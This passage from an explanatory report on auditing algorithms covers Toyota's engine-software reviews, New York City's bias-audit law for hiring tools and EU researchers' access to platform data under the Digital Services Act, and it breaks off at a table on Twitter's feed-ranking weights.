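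Since May 2016, EU rules have required manufacturers to explain to approval authorities, in confidence, every strategy that changes how the emissions controls work. New models have also had to pass a road test since September 2017, although at first they could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides. Officials were already preparing the road test before the scandal (ICCT, 2014). A regulation that took effect in September 2020 gives approval authorities access to any vehicle software and algorithms they consider necessary.

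### Two reviews of Toyota's engine software

In 2009 and 2010 Toyota recalled millions of cars because the accelerator pedal could stick or get trapped by a floor mat. Some drivers reported sudden acceleration that neither fault seemed to explain. In these cars the pedal sends a signal to a computer, which opens the throttle to let more air into the engine. A software fault might therefore open the throttle too. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, asked NASA to investigate.

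The second review came from a lawsuit against Toyota. In 2007 Jean Bookout's 2005 Camry crashed in Oklahoma, injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. The plaintiffs' lawyers hired Michael Barr, a specialist in embedded software, who testified at the trial in October 2013.

| | NASA's software team | Barr's team |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Four months in 2010 | About 18 months |
| Place | Offices that Toyota controlled | A guarded room without internet access |
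| Code | Mainly the main engine computer of the four-cylinder 2005 Camry | Several models, and the chip that monitors the main computer |
| Methods | Automatic scans, mathematical models, simulations and tests on cars | Close reading that built on NASA's work, plus evidence from tests on cars |
| Conclusion | Found no software cause | Software probably caused Bookout's crash |

Toyota cooperated closely with NASA. Its engineers met the software team several times a day and dealt with more than 100 formal requests. According to the software appendix to NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011), the team focused on one version because time was short.

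NASA's methods included model checking, which explores every possible sequence of events in a simplified version of a program. The team found some potential faults this way, but they required unrealistic delays between events, and the team could not connect any of them to unintended acceleration.

Barr focused on what would happen if part of the program stopped. The engine computer ran many small programs, called tasks. One, which he called Task X, set the throttle and ran several safety checks. He testified that a change to a single bit of memory could stop this task and leave the throttle open. A separate mechanism was supposed to restart the computer after such a failure, but it could fail to detect that Task X had stopped.

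Experts for the plaintiffs stopped the task in real Camrys, and the driver lost control of the throttle. Barr said that if the driver was already braking when the task stopped, a backup might not act until she took her foot off the brake, which few people would do in a speeding car.

### Why the conclusions differed

Barr had more time and more code than NASA, and could start from NASA's findings. He also said that some of the information NASA had relied on from Toyota was wrong. Toyota had told NASA that the computer's main memory could detect and correct errors, but Barr said the 2005 Camry's could not. Toyota had also said that the program used at most 41 per cent of its stack, the memory set aside for unfinished work. Barr calculated 94 per cent, not counting functions that call themselves, which may use still more of the stack. If a stack overflows, the program can overwrite other data,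 much as the Alcotest overwrote a breath reading.

The teams were also answering different questions. According to a passage quoted by the National Academies, NHTSA wanted to know whether a previously unknown electronic defect might exist and justify a formal investigation. The Oklahoma jury had to decide what probably caused one crash. A fault that NASA could reasonably describe as possible but unproven might have been enough to persuade a jury that had also heard about skid marks and the driver's actions.

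Public statements made the disagreement look sharper than it was. When the Department of Transportation announced NASA's results in February 2011, Secretary Ray LaHood said there was "no electronic-based cause" for dangerous acceleration in Toyotas. NASA's more cautious report said that the system was too complex for anyone to prove it could not cause unintended acceleration, and that failing to find a cause there did not rule one out.

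### What remains disputed

The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard. Toyota settled before the jury could set punitive damages. The jurors did not specify in their verdict which software fault they blamed, and nobody has shown that a memory bit changed in Bookout's car. Restarting the computer could erase such a change, so the lack of a trace doesn't show whether one occurred.

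Toyota blamed driver error. NHTSA examined data recorders from 58 crashed Toyotas, and most showed no braking, which suggests that many drivers had pressed the wrong pedal. Barr argued that a recorder could be wrong about braking if the software had failed. Driver error may explain some crashes and software failure others. Barr's tests make a software failure plausible, but they do not show how often one happens on the road.

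Outsiders cannot easily check either review. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy whose clients have included lawyers suing Toyota, complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult to learn how NASA reached its conclusions. Officials removed some details from the published software appendix, including the number of tasks. A court order keeps Barr's full report, about 800 pages, confidential. The plaintiffs paid for the report, which is a reason for caution about his conclusions, though Toyota's experts had the chance to challenge them at trial.

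After NASA's report, NHTSA proposed requiring data recorders in all new cars, then withdrew the plan in 2019 because nearly all new cars already had one. In 2012 it proposed requiring brake override, which cuts engine power when a driver presses both pedals. It does not appear to have made that rule final, but Toyota and other manufacturers adopted the feature voluntarily. Brake override would help with a trapped pedal whether or not anyone had read the code. It might not help with a software failure, because Barr found that Toyota had put the override in Task X.

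## New York City: from a source code bill to audits of hiring tools

Volkswagen's software for detecting tests went unnoticed partly because American regulators relied on the company to list its own emissions software. New York City has had similar trouble with self-reporting. Its agencies never gave a full account of the algorithms they used, and employers could later decide for themselves whether a law on hiring software applied to them.

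### A source code bill becomes a task force

In August 2017 New York City Council member James Vacca introduced a bill covering agencies that used automated systems to target services, impose penalties or direct policing. It would have required each agency to publish the system's source code. The year before, French law had made such code available on request. Vacca's bill would also have required agencies to let people enter data and see the result, which might have been as useful as publishing the code. If BOSCO had had a public test page like this, Civio could have compared the program's results with those of its own calculator.

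City officials objected that published code would help hackers, that people would learn to manipulate the systems, and that private vendors owned some of the software. Spain's government later made similar arguments about security and copyright. The argument about manipulation was stronger in New York, at least for policing and fraud detection, because someone could keep changing the details they entered on a test page until the system stopped flagging them. The bill required the city to publish only code, not the parameters of trained models.

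In December 2017 the council passed a version that replaced both duties with a task force. That version became Local Law 49 of 2018, which required the task force to recommend how the city should explain automated decisions and check them for unequal effects, but gave it no power to demand information from agencies.

The task force began work in May 2018 and had difficulty learning what systems existed. In April 2019 two of its academic members, Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas, complained to the council that the city had not given them the information they wanted about actual systems. Officials cited privacy and security. Members also disagreed about the law's definition of an automated decision system, which was broad enough that it might include ordinary spreadsheets. The November 2019 final report made general recommendations but did not include a full list of the city's systems. *Null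 Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes the city's early efforts at transparency as "longstanding but troubled".

A 2022 law requires city agencies to report their algorithmic tools every year. The city says its March 2026 report covered a record number of tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). But the city still relies on each agency to report its own tools.

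### Who decides which hiring tools count

In 2020 another council member, Laurie Cumbo, proposed regulating the software that employers use to screen job applicants. Her bill became Local Law 144 in December 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023 after two delays. It was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to Wright and colleagues.

The law applies to an "automated employment decision tool". AGORA's *NYC Local Law 144* (2021), an unofficial copy of the text, defines such a tool as a process based on machine learning, statistics or similar methods that produces a score, classification or recommendation. The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. The law expressly excludes spreadsheets and calculators, perhaps to avoid the task force's argument.

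The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, narrowed the definition in its rules. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that a tool counts only if the employer does one of the following:

- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives that output more weight than any other criterion
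- uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way

Suppose two banks rank applicants with the same product. One gives the product's score half the weight, and experience and a written test a quarter each, so the law covers its tool. The other weights all three equally, so the law does not apply. Applicants cannot see which weights a bank uses. Each bank decides for itself whether the law covers its tool, and no official has to approve that decision.

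An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it no more than a year before using it, and must publish a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must tell applicants who live in the city that it will use the tool and which characteristics the tool assesses. Applicants may ask for a different selection process, but the employer need not provide one unless another law requires it. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

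The law does not require anyone to disclose source code, even to the auditor, and it does not set a passing score. An employer can publish a very poor result and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other discrimination laws still apply.

### Working out an impact ratio

The required calculation starts with each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants whom the tool selects. Dividing that rate by the highest group's rate gives the impact ratio. Under a federal guideline known as the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of possible discrimination, though it does not prove it.

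In this invented example, every applicant is either Black or white.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 300 | 145 | 48.3% | 1.00 |
| Women | 300 | 125 | 41.7% | 0.86 |
| White | 400 | 190 | 47.5% | 1.00 |
| Black | 200 | 80 | 40.0% | 0.84 |
| White men | 200 | 100 | 50.0% | 1.00 |
| White women | 200 | 90 | 45.0% | 0.90 |
| Black men | 100 | 45 | 45.0% | 0.90 |
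| Black women | 100 | 35 | 35.0% | 0.70 |

The ratios by sex and by race are both above 0.8, but the ratio for Black women is 0.70. New York's rules require audits to calculate ratios for combinations of sex and race, so an audit would show the lower ratio.

A low ratio in a small group can easily arise by chance. If a tool selects each applicant with a probability of one half, whatever their group, there is a 13 per cent chance that it will select seven or fewer from a group of 20. Compared with a large group selected at 50 per cent, that gives a ratio of 0.7 or less. The rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. This avoids some misleading figures, but it means that audits often report nothing about Native American or Pacific Islander applicants.

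### What the ratio cannot show

An impact ratio does not measure validity, which is whether the tool picks people who would do the job well. A tool that chose applicants at random would get ratios close to 1 in large groups but be useless to the employer. The law also requires figures only for sex, race and ethnicity, so a video interview tool that marked down older applicants or people with a speech impairment could still get perfect ratios.

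Many tools produce scores instead of selecting people. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median, the middle score of the whole sample. This can miss a large difference among the highest scorers. Suppose two groups have 200 applicants each, and 100 in each group score above the median, so the ratio of their rates is 1. If the employer interviews only the 40 highest scorers, and 30 of them come from the first group, the selection rates are 15 and 5 per cent, a ratio of 0.33.

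Applicants who don't state their sex or race are a more common problem. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024, and 83 per cent lacked this information for some applicants. To see how much that could matter, they assumed that all the applicants with missing data belonged to a single group. If *s* of the *a* applicants known to be in the group were selected, and *x* applicants have missing data, the group's true selection rate lies between *s*/(*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*).

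Suppose that, in the example above, 60 more people had applied without stating their sex. If all 60 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 125/360, or 34.7 per cent. If it selected them all, the rate would be 185/360, or 51.4 per cent. With the men's rate unchanged, the women's ratio, reported as 0.86, could actually be anywhere from 0.72 to 1.06.

On this assumption, 70 per cent of the ratios in the audits that gave the number of missing applicants could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they instead assumed that the missing applicants were divided among the groups in the same way as the known ones, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

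Some audits show very little about how the tool performs when employers use it. The rules allow invented test data if there are too few real applicants, and at least one auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores will look fair whatever the tool does. An employer may also rely on data the vendor has pooled from many customers, which may include very little of the employer's own. Cen and Alur (2024) add in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules don't specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring decision.

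Access to the source code would not fill these gaps. New York's auditors often lack basic facts about the applicants, whereas the French benefits fund's statisticians knew which households the score had flagged.

### 391 employers and 18 audits

Wright and colleagues tested the law from an applicant's point of view. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask about anything they might have missed. In total, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

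These numbers look dismal, but they don't show that 373 employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit might

- not use such a tool
- not know about the law
- have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool
- still be looking for an auditor
- have an audit that it has chosen not to publish
- have published it somewhere hard to find

Similarly, an employer without a public notice might email notices to applicants, which the students could not see because they did not apply for jobs.

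Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that violate the law, because they don't know which employers it covers. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool fell outside the law.

The sample was limited mostly to employers that hire Cornell graduates or offer many internships, and 124 of the 391 had no jobs open in New York City at the time. Even among the 267 that did, only 14 had published an audit. Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found audits for about 2 per cent of the 500 largest American companies.

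Employers can also move out of the law's scope by changing how they use a tool. Applicants may benefit if this makes employers rely less on an unreliable score. But an employer could also claim to have made the change without making it, and applicants have no way to check. Nevada avoids this problem with slot machines because a casino needs approval before it can use one. Gerchick and colleagues similarly recommend that employers register an audit before they use a hiring tool. Wright and colleagues would apply the law to any system that produces a score or ranking of applicants, however much weight the employer says it gives the result.

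### What auditors said in private

For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people working with the new law, including auditors. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then refused to publish it, as Wright and colleagues report. Auditors also said that, in their experience, many, perhaps most, tools on the market had ratios below 0.8.

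Employers have a rational motive to hide a bad audit. A published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant sue, or attract the attention of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for ignoring Local Law 144 at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day, while a discrimination case could cost much more. The federal threat may have weakened since a 2025 executive order called into question liability for practices with unequal effects, but the order's consequences for employers are still unclear.

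The published results are consistent with this account. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Before the study began, one employer had taken down an audit that showed two low ratios. The employer did not reply when the researchers asked about it, and may have stopped using the tool. The auditors' accounts are hard to check because the auditors cannot name their clients, and they may have seen an unusual selection of tools. But they had little commercial reason to say that their clients were suppressing results, which makes that claim more credible.

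Auditors also complained that they could not get the data they needed. Most employers lease their tools, and the vendor usually controls the model and its training data. New York's law applies only to the employer, so an auditor's client may be willing to cooperate but have little to hand over.

### The state audit of December 2025

The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, examined how DCWP enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. Timko and Schmidt summarise the findings in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and would probably benefit from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper's briefing gives the same main figures.

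DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's office reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and publication. DCWP had not used its own written procedure for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

The 32 companies came from lists compiled at Cornell and by the American Civil Liberties Union, so all of them had already published an audit. The comparison therefore shows how poorly DCWP checked employers that had at least tried to comply. It does not cover employers that had published nothing, which might have committed the worst violations.

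DCWP mostly waited for complaints, and the Comptroller's office counted only two during the period it examined, according to Hoodline (2026), a local news site. Staff from the Comptroller's office tested the system by calling 311, the city's general helpline, and 75 per cent of their calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. DCWP had not investigated why there were so few complaints, though applicants would probably not know they had grounds to complain if the employer never disclosed that it used a tool.

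In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the head of DCWP had told the council that her agency was not expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. She described the agency's approach as "education-first".

DCWP told the Comptroller that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That may be true, but DCWP had reviewed only companies with published audits, so it was unlikely to find such evidence. It accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to route complaints properly, monitor the yearly audits and use outside technical expertise. It declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, to study why complaints were so rare, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller identified.

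### Enforcement in 2026

DCWP's approach to enforcement changed when Samuel Levine, a former federal consumer protection official, became its commissioner in early 2026. The new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, also increased its budget and staff. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, warns of more aggressive investigations and advises companies to list their hiring tools. In a speech that autumn, Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws against technology companies, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

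As of early December, DCWP does not appear to have announced a case under Local Law 144 in 2026. The initiatives it has publicised have dealt more with prices and subscriptions. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees.

### Has an audit led anyone to correct a tool?

Of the 116 published audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined, 53 per cent included at least one ratio below 0.8, which is a warning sign. These low ratios were always in comparisons by race or by race and sex together. An audit report often contains dozens of ratios, so many reports can include a low one even if low ratios are as rare as in the earlier study, which found nine out of 386. Some of the low ratios may be due to chance or small groups.

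No published audit is known to have led an employer or vendor to correct a biased tool, though a correction could have happened without anyone outside noticing. Of the 25 audit reports from 2023 that Gerchick and colleagues found, only 13 had a counterpart for 2024, and some employers had overwritten the old report with the new one. The reports often left out the tool's version number, so if a ratio improved, readers could not tell whether the vendor had changed the tool or different people had applied.

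Even without enforcement, the law led some employers to stop using hiring tools in the city, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). This may have protected applicants from a biased tool, but the people who now read their applications may also be biased, and the law does not require anyone to measure their bias.

The best evidence of bias in a commercial hiring tool came from researchers outside the city's audit system. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4.2 million applications made between 2018 and 2022 to 156 employers that used software from pymetrics, a company that assessed applicants through online games. Across all jobs, the software recommended 58.3 per cent of white applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The company's own researchers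 had earlier reported pooled results with no differences large enough to prompt scrutiny.

When Bommasani and colleagues looked at each position separately, 10.6 per cent of those with enough data had a ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants and a difference too large to attribute to chance. These positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. Pooling the positions had hidden the problem. Similarly, if a tool recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, the combined figures could look equal. About 60 per cent of applicants had not stated their race, so the study may have missed further cases.

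New York's guidance includes an example in which a vendor pools data from several employers, so an audit that follows it could miss the same disparities. The researchers found them because pymetrics voluntarily gave them the individual records, under an agreement that the company could not edit or veto their work. Local Law 144 gives researchers no right to demand such records from other vendors.

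## The European Union: researchers' access to platform data

Bommasani and colleagues could study pymetrics' hiring software because the company chose to give them its records. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, lets researchers demand records from the largest online platforms and search engines. A company that breaks the Act can be fined up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. Researchers have been able to apply for internal data since late October 2025, but more than a year later no researcher appears to have received any.

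The strictest duties apply to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10 per cent of the population. These services include Facebook, TikTok, Amazon and Google Search. According to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has added ChatGPT to the list as a search engine, and its operator has until the end of December 2026 to comply.

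### Who can ask for what

The Act provides two routes for researchers and a separate set of powers for regulators.

| Route | Who can use it | What they can get | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public data, Article 40(12) | Researchers without commercial interests, inside or outside universities | Data that anyone can see on the platform, in real time where possible | The platform |
| Internal data, Article 40(4) | Vetted researchers affiliated with a research organisation | Data that the platform does not publish | The regulator in the country where the platform is established |
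| Regulators' own access | The Commission and that national regulator | Data and explanations of algorithms; the Commission can also inspect premises | The regulator |

Researchers may use the data only to study "systemic risks" in the EU or what platforms do about them. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), these risks include illegal content and harm to elections, public health, children or fundamental rights.

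A right to public data is useful because nobody can study millions of posts by reading them one at a time. Researchers need an API, an interface through which their programs can request posts in bulk, or permission to scrape, which means having a program copy the pages that users see. Companies have made both harder to get. Twitter, now X, withdrew its free API for researchers in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for studying Facebook, in August 2024.

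Researchers can use platforms' internal data to answer questions that they could not answer from public posts. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which sets out the procedure for vetted researchers, gives examples such as records of what each user saw, data used to personalise recommendations, and the results of A/B tests. In an A/B test, a platform shows two versions of a feature to different users and compares what they do. A researcher could use the results to find out whether a change in ranking led teenagers to see more posts about self-harm. Reading the code would not reveal that, because the effect also depends on the users and the posts.

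The Commission's examples of data that researchers can request do not mention source code or model weights, although the list is open-ended. Officials have broader powers than researchers and can require a company to explain the design, logic and testing of its recommendation system. The Commission can also order access to the company's databases and algorithms.

### From application to platform

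Suppose researchers at a Dutch university want internal data from TikTok, whose EU base is in Ireland. Their request would go through these steps:

1. The team applies through the Commission's online portal. Each member must prove affiliation with a research organisation and independence from commercial interests. The team must also disclose its funding, show that it can protect the data, justify the data and time period it wants, connect the project to systemic risks, and promise to publish the results free of charge.
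2. The team can apply to the Dutch regulator or directly to Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. If it chooses the Dutch regulator, that regulator makes an initial assessment, but the Irish one decides.
3. Within 80 working days, the Irish regulator either explains why it cannot proceed or sends TikTok a "reasoned request", which obliges the company to give access by a set date and on set terms. The regulator can extend its own deadline if it gives reasons and a new date.
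4. TikTok has 15 days to ask for changes. It must argue that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also propose another way to meet the researchers' needs. The regulator has 15 days to decide.
5. If TikTok disagrees with the decision, it has five working days to ask for mediation, which the regulator may decline. Otherwise the two sides have 20 working days to appoint a mediator and begin, and up to 40 more to reach agreement. If they fail, the regulator's decision stands.

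If every stage took its full time, with no extensions, the process would last 145 working days and 30 calendar days, or nearly eight months. A platform could also go to court. *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a briefing by the law firm Matheson, advises companies that they may need to use Irish appeal procedures as soon as a request arrives if they believe the researcher is entitled to no data.

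The regulator also sets the conditions of access, and can let researchers download the data or require them to work in a secure environment that logs everything they do. These restrictions resemble a court's protective order, but the European Commission tried to prevent terms as impractical as the pen and paper that Cybergenetics first offered the defence in *Pickett*. Platforms should not restrict researchers' choice of analytical software unless the regulator's conditions allow it. Secure environments must provide enough computing power for the project, and platforms should supply documents that explain the data, such as records of changes to the system.

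### Twenty-seven requests in 2024

The procedure took much longer to set up than the Commission had planned, and the delay became the main finding of *Regulating pressing systemic risks* (Halil, Kollnig and Tamò-Larrieux, 2025). Between March and June 2024, the three researchers sent a request to the regulator in each of the 27 member states. They asked only for statistics on illegal content, such as how many items a platform had removed and how long removal usually took. They attached a data management plan that their university's data protection officer had approved.

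Twenty-five regulators replied, after an average of 18.7 days, and none provided any data. The regulators in Luxembourg, Sweden and Malta agreed to process the request and then changed their minds. Many regulators said they were waiting for the Commission's detailed rules. Others lacked powers under national law. Slovenia's regulator said that processing a request in English would break the country's administrative law.

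All 27 requests failed, but only six went to the regulator of a country where the platform was established, which makes the result less damning. The other 21 concerned Wikipedia, which had no EU base according to the Commission's website. It had recently established one in the Netherlands, so 12 regulators replied that the Dutch were responsible. The study mostly showed that regulators were clearly not ready several months after the Act had become fully applicable.

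The Commission had planned to adopt its detailed rules in early 2024 but did not adopt them until July 2025. Halil and colleagues had objected that the draft let a platform both choose and pay the mediator. Under the final version, the platform still pays, but the regulator has to agree to the choice and check that the mediator is impartial. The researchers had also proposed penalties for regulators that miss deadlines, but the procedure does not include any.

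### A rejected request and an empty queue

The first applicants included a team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities. They wanted to know how paid political content had spread on TikTok before Romania's 2024 presidential election, which the constitutional court annulled after the first round amid allegations of Russian interference. They asked for public posts that TikTok's API did not reliably provide, and for internal records such as posts that users had reported and the company's guidelines for enforcing its rules.

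The team applied on 28 October 2025, as soon as the portal opened and a day before the detailed rules took effect. The Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of the seven criteria, according to Goanta and Iamnitchi's *If at first you don’t succeed*. The application did not say enough about the researchers' independence, data security, the data and time frames they needed, or what they would publish. It also did not prove that they were affiliated with a research organisation, although they worked full-time at universities, because their documents were in the wrong language. The regulator accepts only English and Irish, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*.

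The two criteria the application met were apparently the disclosure of funding and the connection to a systemic risk. The regulator therefore seems to have accepted that the question was worth studying but decided that the team had not shown it could be trusted with the data.

Goanta and Iamnitchi largely blame themselves. They wrote the application as they would for a research grant, but it was a legal procedure whose outcome could be challenged in court. They advise future applicants to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start, and concede that they applied too early, before the regulators had published much guidance. Their account is generous to the regulator. Applicants should not have to be rejected to learn which languages a regulator reads, and its staff could have asked for a translation.

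The delay also mattered, because Romania held its new election in May 2025, five months before anyone could apply. Even a perfect application could only have helped to explain the interference afterwards.

By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications, mostly for data from social media platforms, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The next day, Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that a Commission official had said no researcher had obtained access but regulators were getting closer to granting it.

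In September Katrin Weller, who studies social media data at the German research institute GESIS, told a conference that regulators had not yet approved any request, according to notes on her talk in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). As of early December, there appears to be no public report of an approval, a delivery of data or a finding based on such data. Researchers have therefore found no problems through this route, but they have not yet had a chance to.

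The applications have stalled in vetting. No regulator appears to have sent the platforms an order, so refusals by platforms have not caused this delay. Ireland's regulator decides on applications for data from most of the large platforms, so much of the work falls on one authority. Researchers must submit a separate application for each platform they want to compare, and describe the data they need without knowing exactly what the companies hold. The Act's procedure requires platforms to publish catalogues of their data to help with this, but Weller called the existing ones underdeveloped and superficial.

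### Privacy, security and trade secrets

While the Commission was drafting the procedure, platforms argued that their data were highly sensitive and that researchers might handle them carelessly. The best-known precedent supports their argument. In the 2010s an academic at Cambridge used a personality quiz to collect information about tens of millions of Facebook users, most of whom had never taken the quiz, and passed it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy.

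Researchers reply that platforms regularly sell the same data to paying customers, as Bruns notes. This is a good answer for public posts, but a weaker one for a record of every video someone watched, which platforms do not normally sell and which could reveal an illness or the person's sexuality. For such records, the better answer is that researchers are vetted and analyse the data in secure environments, without taking them away. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept that access to such sensitive data needs strict safeguards, even though they failed to meet them.

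A platform can also reasonably object on security grounds, since someone who knows exactly how it detects spam can write spam that it will miss. But the platform must show that the vulnerability is significant, and the regulator must consider whether the conditions of access already deal with it. This resembles the weighing of risks that Spain's Supreme Court found missing in the BOSCO case.

The European Commission treats trade secrets much as the New Jersey appeals court did in *Pickett*. Commercial concerns can justify tighter confidentiality, but not an automatic refusal of access.

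A company can also limit disclosure by interpreting "data" narrowly, since neither the Act nor the detailed rules define the word. According to a summary of *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026), platforms tend to reduce it to predefined sets of aggregated, anonymised numbers. Aggregates protect users, but they can hide the problem a researcher is looking for, as the pooled results for pymetrics did.

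If safeguards allow only the approved team to see the data, other scientists cannot check its results. Goanta and Iamnitchi suggest that journals may need new forms of peer review for such work.

### The fine against X

The rules on access to public data have produced a clearer result. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first penalty under the DSA. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) reports that €40 million of this was for failing to give researchers proper access to public data. X's paid "blue checkmark" had also misled users about who was behind an account, and its archive of advertisements was unreliable and not transparent enough.

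The details became public in an unusual way. The Judiciary Committee of the US House of Representatives obtained the decision by subpoena, and its Republican majority published it in January 2026 as proof of European censorship. The Commission has to publish a version of its own eventually. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, describe what the document says about X's treatment of researchers:

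- For five months after the duty took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none.
- In May 2024 it accepted 4.7 per cent of applications.
- It mentioned only three employees who assessed applications, all part-time.
- It sometimes took more than a month to reply, while giving applicants two weeks to answer its own questions.
- It asked applicants for more information on one point and then rejected them on another.

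X also turned away researchers from outside the EU, although the Act requires only that their work concern risks in the EU. It interpreted those risks narrowly, arguing that research should examine how its system worked, not how people misused it. Under that interpretation, a study of propaganda accounts before an election might not qualify. The Commission rejected it. The Commission also held that X could not use its terms of service to ban eligible researchers from scraping public pages.

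The access X did grant was equivalent to a product it sold to anyone for $5,000 a month. This undermines any claim that the data were too sensitive to share, and means X's restrictions mainly kept out people who could not pay. However, the Commission found no breach in how long the access lasted.

Marsh works for AlgorithmWatch, which had tried and failed to get data from X, and Seiling coordinates a project that tracks researchers' applications, so neither is disinterested. But the most telling facts come from X's internal documents, which the Commission used its own powers to obtain. The Commission learned from these documents that X had three part-time reviewers, which researchers could not have shown, though they had complained about X for years.

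X approved unusually few applications. It rejected about three-quarters, while TikTok approved about three-quarters, according to Bruns' notes on another conference talk. But researchers have found the data from TikTok's API incomplete and inaccurate, and in October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that both TikTok and Meta had failed to provide adequate access.

The decision required X to provide free access to its API without undue delay and to stop excluding researchers because of where they lived or worked. The Commission accepted X's action plan in July 2026, although the Board for Digital Services, made up of national regulators, had found it inadequate overall, according to MLex's *X's action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026). X has six months to carry out the plan, until about mid-January 2027. The Star's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content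 violations* (2026) reported that an independent auditor will check the measures. X challenged the Commission's decision in the EU's General Court in February 2026, but the court appears not to have published a judgment by early December.

### What the Commission learned about recommendations

The Commission has learned more about recommendation systems through its own powers than researchers have through the Act. In February 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's design was addictive. The design combined highly personalised recommendations, autoplaying videos, an endless feed and frequent notifications. The Commission said it had examined TikTok's internal data and documents as well as published research. In its view, the company had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as the time children spent on the app at night. TikTok rejected the findings.

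TikTok users can see for themselves that the feed never ends. Officials could add evidence of what the company knew about the effects, but they do not appear to have published the figures. They also do not seem to have announced a specific fault in any platform's recommendation code. Outsiders therefore have to take much of the Commission's reasoning on trust until it publishes a final decision or a court reviews one.

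The investigation also tested TikTok's account of its risks. Large platforms must assess their risks every year and pay an outside auditor to check whether they comply with the Act. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), a review for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, describes the Commission's recent cases as tests of those assessments.

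*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) calls the published assessments and audits "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand". The outlet that published the article built a search tool that lets an AI assistant find passages in them. The tool will help readers compare companies, but it cannot supply internal records that a company left out.

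### The code that Twitter published

On 31 March 2023, five months after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter went further than the DSA requires in one respect by publishing much of the source code that selected posts for its "For You" feed.

Readers learned a good deal about how the feed worked. The program gathered about 1,500 candidate posts for each user, roughly half of them from accounts the user followed. A neural network then estimated the probability that the user would respond to each post in various ways. The program multiplied each probability by a fixed weight and added up the results. Twitter published the weights it was using in April 2023, and three of them are enough to show the effect on two invented posts:

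| Predicted response | Weight | Probability for post A | Probability for post B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 3% |
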